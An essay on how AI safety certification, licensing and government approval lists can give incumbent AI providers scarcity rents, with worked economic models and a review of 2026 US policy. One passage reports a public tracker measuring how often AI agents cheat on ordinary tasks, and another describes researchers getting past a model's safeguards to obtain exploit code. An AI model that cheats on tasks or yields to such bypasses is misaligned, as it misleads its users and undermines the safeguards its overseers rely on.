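# When safety certification creates scarcity rents for incumbent AI providers

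## What safety certification and scarcity rents are

Safety certification is a finding by an authorised body, the certifier, that a company or product meets a set safety standard. The certifier does the testing and may be a public agency or a private firm. Aircraft and electrical appliances have gone through such checks for decades, and many researchers and policymakers now want something similar for advanced AI. Buyers can use a certificate to judge safety, which they cannot easily assess for themselves. A certificate can also bring its holders extra income, and the part of that income that exists only because few firms hold the certificate is called a scarcity rent.

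Suppose three AI providers hold a safety certificate. A fourth has built a comparable system and applied for the same review, but the certifier is fully booked and cannot start for nine months. Meanwhile, a state benefits agency invites bids for an AI system to process claims. Only certified firms may bid, so the three compete only with one another. Nobody has shown whether the fourth system is safe, which is why the agency requires a certificate.

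### Registration, certification and licensing

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, a case for limiting the state's role in the economy, Friedman (1962) set out three degrees to which a government can restrict entry to a trade.

Registration requires suppliers to put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn anyone away. Friedman's example is the taxi driver, whose number is displayed in the cab so that a passenger who comes to harm can identify him. Under certification, the authority attests that someone has a certain skill, but people without the certificate may still practise. In most American states in Friedman's day, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could use the title "certified public accountant". Under licensing, nobody may do the work without permission. A person who practises medicine without a licence, for example, risks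 a fine or jail.

Under registration, an AI company would notify an authority that a model exists. Under certification, it could obtain a seal for the model but could lawfully release it without one. Under licensing, it could not lawfully release the model without a licence.

These differences affect how much a restriction can earn for the people it favours. If the accountants' examination becomes needlessly hard and certified accountants' fees rise, clients can hire uncertified ones, so Friedman argued that certification gives its holders little room to exploit the public. Under licensing, clients can't turn to uncertified accountants. But certification can become licensing for particular tasks, and Friedman noticed that many states had begun to reserve a growing range of tasks for certified accountants. The benefits agency's contract has the same effect on a small scale, because the fourth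 provider can sell to anyone except the agency.

### What counts as a scarcity rent

A scarcity rent is the extra income a firm earns because only a limited number of firms are allowed to supply a product. The income is extra in the sense that the firm would keep supplying the product without it.

Suppose supplying one user costs $10 a month, including computing, staff, certification and an ordinary return to investors, so a provider will stay in business at that price. Each provider can serve 100,000 users. At $10, buyers want the service for 400,000 users, and every $3 increase in price cuts that number by 100,000. Four providers can meet the demand at $10, but three can serve only 300,000 users, so buyers bid the price up to $13. Each of the three then collects $300,000 a month more than it needs to keep supplying the service. If the fourth firm passes its review, the price falls back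 to $10 and the three no longer earn the extra $300,000 each.

These numbers also illustrate Friedman's point about certificates. Suppose buyers can choose the uncertified fourth firm but value the certificate at $1 a user. The fourth firm can sell at $10, so the certified firms can charge no more than $11, and the rent falls from $3 to $1. It returns to $3 only if buyers must use a certified provider.

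The term "scarcity rent" is familiar in environmental economics. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton 2001) applies it to permits like those the United States introduced for sulphur dioxide in 1990, which traded at about $150 per ton of emissions when the paper was written. In Fullerton's model, a cap on pollution reduces output of the polluting good and raises its price. Production costs do not change, so a firm that received its permits free keeps the difference as scarcity rent. If the government auctions the permits instead, the firms' bids pass that rent to the treasury. The victims of the pollution gain the same amount in both cases, because the cap protects them whether or not firms keep the rent.

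Other kinds of income can look just like a scarcity rent in a company's accounts. The most obvious is the reward for a better product. Imagine that all four providers may bid, and that one of them has a system which saves the agency $4 a month per user more than any rival's. It costs $10 to supply and sells for $13. The margin is $3, the same as before, but admitting another certified firm would not remove it. Competitors would have to copy or beat the system. (Economists often call this temporary margin a rent too, which adds to the confusion.)

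Money spent on safety can also earn a return. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest. Suppose the provider spends $2 a user on better safeguards, which save each customer $3 in errors, and raises its price by $2.20. The extra 20 cents is a 10 per cent return, which includes no rent if investors could get about 10 per cent elsewhere. In the paper's model, competition among the businesses that buy access generally leads to more investment in safety, so the incentive doesn't depend on shutting anyone out.

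Monopoly profit is harder to distinguish from a scarcity rent, because both come with a restricted supply and a high price. The difference is who restricts the supply. In the example, a single firm able to serve the whole market would choose to serve only 200,000 users at $16 each, for a profit of $1.2 million a month, even though no rule stops it from serving more. The three certified firms sell all they can and still earn a rent, because someone else has fixed the number of firms. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, treat the value of permits and the profit of a monopolist as separate sources of gain. A firm can have both. The three certified providers might well notice that they earn more by selling less, and their margin would then be part rent and part monopoly profit.

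Scarcity rent is the part of a certified company's profit margin that would disappear if the certifier promptly reviewed everyone who applied. A high profit margin by itself is weak evidence of scarcity rent.

### Why buyers want certification at all

Safety certificates can create rents, but buyers need them when they cannot judge safety for themselves. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of this problem, with used cars as its example. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then drops, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

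Akerlof used a small model to show that trade can stop entirely when buyers can't observe quality. Cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality of *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, and a buyer values such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. The buyer's valuation is below the price at every price, so no car is sold.

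The market for AI has not collapsed like this, but some of the same conditions exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A careful developer bears the cost of its precautions, while a careless one can make similar claims for less. The hidden differences can be very large. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reported rates from 0.8 per cent of runs for the best model to 62.8 per cent for the worst. A benefits agency could hardly have worked out those rates from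 a sales demonstration. InternetUA added that most public safety data still come from the developers' own tests.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better information helps. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions that they could delegate to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them duds. Showing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid the duds, enough to offset a doubling of their number in the pool. It did not make people delegate more often. Even those who saw full quality information, and mostly picked good systems, delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. The experiment concerned accuracy, and safety is harder to score, but the results suggest that a certificate can steer buyers to better products without persuading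 wary people to buy.

Akerlof listed institutions that arise to solve the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing, and warned that they can concentrate power. In one of his cases, outside investors in India had good reason to fear fraud, so new ventures sought the backing of established "managing agencies" with a reputation for honest dealing. That reputation gave the agencies what Akerlof called a monopoly rent, but only "insofar as their services are limited in supply". Everyone benefited from the trust, but the agencies earned the rent because trusted firms were scarce.

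Informing buyers does not solve the whole problem, because some of the damage from an unsafe product falls on people who never bought it. Economists call this an external harm. Friedman's example is an incompetent doctor who starts an epidemic, harming neighbours who never chose that doctor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system that lets someone make intimate images of another person without consent. The product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim.

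Suppose a safeguard costs the benefits agency $2 a user, saves the agency $1 and saves members of the public $4. An agency that knew this but considered only its own budget would refuse to pay for the safeguard, even though people as a whole would be $3 better off with it. Similarly, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a business which verifies an AI system before using it produces tools and safety knowledge that others share, but pays the full cost itself. Businesses also check too little when they do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause.

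Hidden quality and external harm therefore support different remedies. If the only problem is that buyers cannot judge quality, a certificate is enough, since anyone who then picks an uncertified provider does so knowingly. External harm is a reason for stronger measures, such as legal liability, a tax or a licence, because the person who takes the risk is not the one who suffers from it. Friedman accepted that argument in principle but still opposed medical licences because, he argued, doctors had used them to keep other doctors out.

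### Two meanings of a high barrier

The phrase "high barrier" in that complaint is ambiguous. It can mean a test that is difficult or expensive to pass. It can also mean a limit on how many firms can hold the certificate, either because a rule caps the number or because certifiers can complete only so many reviews in a year.

A safety standard can be demanding without limiting the number of providers. Suppose the certifier introduces a rigorous test that adds $2 a user to every provider's costs, and reviews all applicants within weeks. All four firms pass, and the price rises from $10 to $12. Buyers are paying for the extra safety and no provider earns a rent, so the higher price is not a sign of privilege.

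Places can also be limited without a demanding standard. Sulphur dioxide permits are limited in number, but a firm doesn't have to demonstrate competence to hold one. In the AI example, the certifier might use a short questionnaire that any firm could pass, but have only enough staff to process three firms. The price would then be $13, including $3 of rent, and the certification would provide very little safety.

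When both kinds of barrier are present, the limit on places raises the rent and the rigorous test lowers it. With three places and the rigorous test, the price is still $13, but costs rise to $12, so the rent falls to $1. A more rigorous test helps an incumbent, meaning a firm that already holds the certificate, only if it also keeps competitors away. Pollution rules differ in a similar way. *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2001) finds that taxes and certain direct regulations can protect the environment as well as limits on quantity do, without leaving scarcity rents in private hands.

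A safety standard may be so hard to meet that only three firms in the world can do it. Their extra income still comes from a shortage of suppliers, but faster review would not remove it, and certifiers could admit a fourth firm only by accepting a less safe system. Whether the standard is worth the higher prices depends on how much harm it prevents.

A limit on numbers can also be presented as a quality standard. Friedman recounts that during the Depression the American Medical Association's education council told medical schools they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors in the next five years than in the previous five. Friedman thought many of the profession's leaders sincerely believed they were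 defending quality, and he did not accuse them of plotting to raise their incomes. We can't tell from the immigration figures alone that they were wrong, because the figures don't show how many of the refugees were good doctors. But the association also urged states to admit only citizens to practice, and citizenship has no bearing on whether a doctor can treat a patient. Similarly, a rule that AI providers must have traded for five years before applying for review would keep the fourth firm out of the benefits contract however safe its system was.

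## How safety status comes to earn revenue for AI companies

In the example, the fourth provider lost one contract because it had no certificate. The loss could be larger or smaller, depending on who treats certified companies differently. If judges alone were more lenient toward certified companies, the provider would face higher legal bills but could keep its customers. If the law required a certificate before release, the provider would have no customers.

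### Government contracts

The benefits agency is invented, but the US government already buys cloud software in a similar way. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. A company without FedRAMP authorisation loses most direct sales to agencies, although it can often sell to them through a larger cloud provider that has one. If the review keeps competitors away, taxpayers pay the resulting higher prices.

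FedRAMP covers matters such as encryption and access to data, so an authorisation is not evidence that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack. For years a company also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor its application, and a start-up with excellent security might not have one. In March 2025 the programme announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies more on automated checks and needs no sponsor. That August it gave priority on this route to conversational AI services for everyday use by federal staff. Quicker reviews should lower any rent that authorised chatbot makers earn, but makers of other software may wait longer if the same reviewers handle both.

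AI companies with access to federal customers haven't always charged them high prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for the first year, presumably hoping to earn more once agencies relied on them.

A government can also exclude a company for reasons unrelated to any test. Axios' *Scoop* (27 June 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after he and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models. Rivals can win business from such a decision even if their products are no safer.

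### Protection in court

A certificate can also reduce what a developer expects to pay people who sue it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two American schemes of this kind. Both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private certifiers that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers.

Under a law enacted in spring 2026, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2025–26 session, would have gone further. It would have shielded developers that met an accredited private body's standards from tort liability, meaning claims for compensation by people they had harmed.

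Suppose lawsuits cost each of four AI providers $1 per user per month, and certification cuts that to 40 cents. A certified provider can then undercut an uncertified one by 60 cents, or charge the same price and keep the difference. If all four can get certified promptly, competition lowers prices by 60 cents. If only three can, they may keep the 60 cents as a scarcity rent.

Certification might save the 60 cents by making accidents rarer, in which case nobody loses. It might also do so by reducing the damages that injured people recover, in which case the victims pay for the certified firms' advantage.

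Connecticut's limit of five applies to certifiers, so it does not cap the number of developers that can get certified. Five may be plenty for a pilot in one state. But if all five had long queues, the developers at the front would have the legal advantage to themselves until the others got through. (Developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO, which creates a conflict of interest.)

### Insurers and business buyers

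Businesses that buy cloud software routinely ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the seller's security controls. A seller without one can lose a large customer, even though no law requires the report. No safety certificate is as standard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Early attempts in neighbouring areas include one by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, which combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

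Buyers pay for this kind of certification through higher prices, but they can decide it isn't worth the money. As in Friedman's example of accountants, that choice keeps the rent small unless nearly all large buyers insist on the certificate.

Compulsory insurance would remove that choice. The Institute for Law & AI proposes it as an alternative to IVOs, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's risks would lose its own money and so has good reason to examine safety carefully. The insurer would then act as a certifier, and a developer that found no insurer could not operate lawfully. Coverage could become scarce if only a few insurers were willing to cover a catastrophe.

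### Government review and approved customers

In June 2026 the US government controlled who could use the best models of two AI companies, without any law that licensed such models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though some press accounts describe them as a wait before public release.

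The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) agreed that the framework was voluntary in form, but noted that it would create a government-managed review window before release. Being a trusted partner could also be valuable, since partners would get a powerful model before their competitors.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced this in its *Statement on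 the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of them unprecedented. For years the department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the underlying technology or source code was also transferred.

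According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including much weaker ones and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension took a supplier off the market while leaving the reported capability widely available.

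Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out that the government had not made the order public. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

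On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, also came out on 26 June, but only to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI submitted names and officials responded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). General release followed on 9 July, a decision that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had linked the day before to further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to meetings between OpenAI and officials.

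### Who gained and who lost

Anthropic lost sales of its two best models, and its customers lost tools they were already using. Automated jobs stopped partway through, as Axios reported in June. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic's competitors gained from the suspension of Fable 5, because companies hurried to replace it with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. How much revenue moved is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July Chinese models were processing a record 58 per cent of the text that American firms sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But Fortune attributed the shift to price and performance, so some of it would have happened without the suspension.

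The episode also doesn't look like a simple case of one company using safety rules against a competitor. Amazon's researchers found the problem, but Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so the suspension cost it sales too. OpenAI could expect to win customers while Fable 5 was offline, but then had to hold back its own new model for 13 days.

The approved customers had a clearer advantage than OpenAI, which had fewer customers under the restriction. OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $30 per million of output for the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and it did not auction the 20 places. The approved companies could buy the model at the normal price, while their competitors could not buy it at all. Like the firms that received free pollution permits in Fullerton's model, they could keep whatever the scarcity was worth.

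A list of this kind can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals while officials test it. It also lets officials choose between two equally trustworthy competitors. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that critics complained the system had no published criteria or appeals process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the system a "backdoor licensing regime".

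Both developers also objected. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

### Restricted versions of a model

A developer can also restrict access without a government order. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but again limited the corresponding Mythos model to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Such a policy may be a safety measure, or it may be foreclosure, which means denying competitors something they need to compete.

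The safety case for restricting Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other, and the public can use a version of the same model with the most dangerous abilities blocked. The restriction still has commercial effects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, so a small security firm outside it may have to compete with companies that have a better tool, even if it would use that tool just as responsibly.

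Another of Anthropic's restrictions is harder to classify. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, and that it abandoned the policy a day after the model's release. The limit could have affected Anthropic's competitors, who also do AI research, but it also has a plausible safety reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei worries that automated research could speed up other dangers, such as the development of biological weapons. But a covert limit gives legitimate researchers no chance to object or ask for an exemption. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic had announced the limit and offered vetted access, as it did with Mythos 5.

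### Amodei's proposal for tests with the power to block release

The European Union's AI Act provides for outside certification of some high-risk products, but no US federal law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release. Amodei wants such a law, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they can carry passengers.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. If the tester found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. The tester could be a public agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Unlike the approved-customer lists, the proposal also calls for safeguards against political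 favouritism.

The developer would lose every sale of a blocked model, which is the point of the policy if the model is dangerous. A shortage of testers could have the same effect on a safe model, depending on whether a developer may release a model while its test is pending. The essay doesn't specify this.

If the fourth provider may not sell its model during its nine-month wait for certification, its three competitors would each earn $300,000 a month in scarcity rent, or $8.1 million in total. Letting it sell during the wait would eliminate that rent but expose the public to an untested model.

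### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes a different approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. It deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

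The bill covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later modifications. These companies would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, covering topics such as its intended uses and risk assessments. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the bill, a developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. It must also register with the Commerce Department by filing details of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. The bill gives officials no power to turn a company away, so this is registration in Friedman's sense and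 cannot create a shortage of suppliers.

Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, meaning the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems. A bad report would not automatically take a model off the market, but if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

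Very large companies must hire an IVO starting one year after the department first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after they become very large, whichever is later. If no IVO qualifies, they can keep selling their models without an assessment. Under a licensing system, the same shortage would keep new models off the market. The costs also fall on the biggest companies first. If assessment cost the three incumbents $2 a user and the smaller fourth provider nothing, the fourth provider would gain a $2 advantage per user.

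This protection for entrants has gaps. A single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. After that year, a developer that could not find an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply.

The yearly audit could cause trouble sooner because its deadline does not depend on the supply of auditors. A developer must hire an auditor within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of becoming large, whichever is later. The maximum penalty is again $1 million a day. A company that had just passed $50 million in revenue over three years would have averaged about $17 million a year, so 17 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue. It would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and a court might well impose a smaller fine. Even so, a shortage of auditors would hurt such a company far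 more than an established rival.

Buyers could also turn the IVO requirement into an advantage for the largest firms. The bill defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer, and smaller developers cannot volunteer for one. If the benefits agency accepted bids only from companies with a federal IVO assessment, a safe provider with $1 billion in revenue could not bid, however quickly the IVOs worked. The bill would let a state adopt such a rule because states would keep control of their own purchasing. It would, however, stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

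The department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so small developers could be sure that it would not extend the heavier duties to them. But better training methods may produce dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and only Congress could then bring those models under the law. The revenue tests leave another gap, because a company that spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not count as large.

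Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model for up to 45 days after making a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its best product for more than twice as long as Anthropic lost Fable 5 before a judge considered whether the decision was reasonable.

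An order could also apply to particular groups of users, so approved-customer lists could return, but this time the order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another order like the one against Anthropic. That order cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, which the government could argue is separate from an imminent catastrophic risk.

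The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Which regimes could create scarcity

| Regime | Status | What a firm without the status loses | Could it create a scarcity rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
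| FedRAMP authorisation | In force | Most direct sales to federal agencies | Yes, if reviews are slow or require a sponsor |
| Connecticut's IVO pilot | Enacted in 2026 | Help in defending lawsuits | Yes, if the approved IVOs cannot meet demand |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | A shield from tort claims | It could have, if certification had been hard to get for reasons other than safety |
| Demands of business buyers | Common for data security, rare for frontier safety | Some contracts | A small one, while buyers can choose uncertified firms |
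| Compulsory insurance | Proposed | The right to operate | Yes, if few insurers offer cover |
| Approved-customer lists | Used in June and July 2026 | For a customer, access to the model | Yes, mainly for approved customers |
| Amodei's mandatory tests | Proposed | The right to release a model that fails | Yes, if models must wait for scarce testers |
| FRONTIER Act: registration | Bill in committee | Up to $10,000 a day until it files | No, because officials cannot refuse a filing |
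| FRONTIER Act: yearly audits | Bill in committee | Up to $1 million a day | Yes, if auditors are scarce |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Bill in committee | Up to $1 million a day for a very large developer, nothing for others | Not before the first IVO is available; later, if IVOs are full or buyers demand an assessment |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Bill in committee | Sales of the suspended model | Temporarily, for makers of competing models |

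## What certified firms gain from keeping others out

A shortage of certificates can arise without anyone planning it, for example because an agency has too few reviewers. But once the shortage exists, the firms that already have certificates profit from it, and a simple model of competition shows how much they would lose if it ended.

### What a fourth firm takes from the other three

In the benefits agency example, each provider could serve only 100,000 users. Real providers can usually rent more computing power and take on more customers, so they have to decide how much to sell. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model of that decision in 1838, and economists still use it for markets with a few large sellers.

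Suppose *n* identical firms hold the certificate, and each decides how many users to serve. The more users they serve in total, the lower the price must be. The monthly price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of users in thousands, so 60,000 users will sign up at $40. Serving a user costs $20 a month.

A firm that serves *q* thousand users while its competitors together serve *R* thousand earns a monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, of *q* × (80 − *q* − *R*). This profit is highest when *q* = (80 − *R*)/2. The firms are identical, so they all choose to serve the same number of users, and *R* equals (*n* − 1)*q*. Solving for *q* gives 80/(*n* + 1). The price is then 20 + 80/(*n* + 1), each user brings in 80/(*n* + 1) above cost, and each firm's profit is 6,400/(*n* + 1)².

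The table compares a market of three firms with a market of four. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most users would have paid and what they pay.

| Per month (money totals in thousands of dollars) | Three firms | Four firms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per user | $40 | $36 | −$4 |
| Users | 60,000 | 64,000 | +4,000 |
| Profit of each incumbent | 400 | 256 | −144 |
| Profit of the three incumbents together | 1,200 | 768 | −432 |
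| Profit of the entrant | 0 | 256 | +256 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 2,048 | +248 |
| Total surplus | 3,000 | 3,072 | +72 |

Most of this money is transferred from the incumbents to users and the entrant. Of the $432,000 that the incumbents lose, $240,000 goes to the original 60,000 users, who each pay $4 less. The other $192,000 goes to the entrant, which attracts 12,000 of those users. Society's gain of $72,000 comes entirely from the 4,000 people who would not pay $40 but sign up at $36.

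Each incumbent's scarcity rent is $144,000 a month, the amount it would lose if the certifier admitted the fourth firm. It would still earn the remaining $256,000 because it would have only three competitors, and faster certification would not remove that profit unless more firms applied.

The table leaves out harm to people outside the market. If the entrant's system would cause more than $72,000 of such harm a month, society would be better off without the system.

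### Why the incumbents can outspend the entrant

The three incumbents would together pay up to $432,000 a month to keep the fourth firm out, while the entrant would pay at most $256,000 to get in. The added competition would cut the industry's total profit from $1.2 million to about $1 million, so the entrant would gain less than the incumbents would lose.

Consumers could change the outcome, because they and the entrant together stand to gain $504,000, more than the incumbents would lose. But an ordinary user would gain only $4 a month, and hardly anyone will study a certification bill or travel to a hearing for that. As the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), someone who campaigns for a lower price spends time and money on it, while people who didn't campaign pay the lower price too. A large group with small individual stakes therefore tends to do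 very little, even when its members would gain a lot in total.

Large customers are an exception. A company that buys the service for 10,000 employees would save $40,000 a month, enough to pay for a lobbyist, so such buyers may be the entrant's most useful allies.

The incumbents face a milder version of Olson's collective action problem. An incumbent acting alone would spend no more than the $144,000 it stands to lose, and the entrant could outbid it. Three firms can easily agree to share the cost of keeping the entrant out, perhaps through a trade association, but agreement gets harder as the industry grows. With twelve incumbents, a thirteenth firm's entry would cost each of them only about $5,000 a month, while the new firm would gain about $33,000.

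### Why a firm may welcome a rule that costs it money

So far certification has cost nothing. Now suppose that every firm must spend $200,000 a month on audits, documents and staff to keep its certificate. Four firms can afford this, and each has $56,000 left. A fifth firm would earn about $178,000 before paying for certification, so it stays out.

The government then adds requirements that raise the cost of certification to $260,000. With four firms in the market, each would lose $4,000 a month, so one of them leaves. The other three then earn $400,000 each before certification costs and $140,000 after them. Each pays $60,000 more for certification than before but is still $84,000 better off.

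Most of that $84,000 comes from the 4,000 extra users each surviving firm picks up when the fourth firm leaves, who bring in $80,000 in profit. The $4 price increase brings in another $64,000 from the 16,000 users each firm already had, but nearly all of that goes toward the new costs. Consumers lose $248,000 a month.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that raising competitors' costs can be more attractive than driving them out with low prices. A firm that sells at a loss loses money now in the hope of charging more later. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in business, because they will sell less. Salop and Scheffman's examples include a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge rises by more than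 its average cost does.

Their model dealt with costs that rise with each unit sold, and Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most later research did the same. A certification bill is usually closer to a fixed cost, which a firm pays however many users it has. A fixed cost affects competition only if it changes which firms are in the market. If the government had raised the bill to $250,000, all four firms would have stayed and each would have lost $50,000. A bill above $256,000 would push the fourth firm out, but the other three would gain only if it were also below $344,000, the point at which they would be no better off than before.

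The model doesn't determine which firm leaves, because all four are identical. In practice, a newcomer with fewer customers and less cash is more likely to leave. Even a firm with a one-in-four chance of leaving would do better on average, because a three-in-four chance of earning $140,000 is worth $105,000, compared with $56,000 before.

A rule can have this effect and still be worthwhile. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer. Large banks could handle the paperwork and other costs far better than small ones, and many small banks disappeared.

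### Can there be too many firms?

In the model, adding a competitor can leave society worse off. When certification costs $200,000, the fourth firm adds $72,000 to total surplus before certification costs but spends $200,000 on certification. Total surplus after certification costs is $2.272 million with four firms, compared with $2.4 million with three and $2.444 million with two.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why firms enter anyway. A newcomer counts all its profit as a gain, even the part it gets by taking business from existing firms, which they call "business stealing". In the example, $192,000 of the fourth firm's $256,000 comes from users who already had a provider. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that in a market of this type, seven firms will enter if three would be best for society, and thirteen will enter if five would be best.

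The rise to $260,000 is accompanied by a fall in total surplus from $2.272 million to $2.22 million. The fall comes from the extra $60,000 that each of the three remaining firms spends to meet the requirements, $180,000 in all. The fourth firm's departure would by itself raise total surplus by $128,000, so the net loss is $52,000. The requirements are worth having if they prevent more than $52,000 of harm a month.

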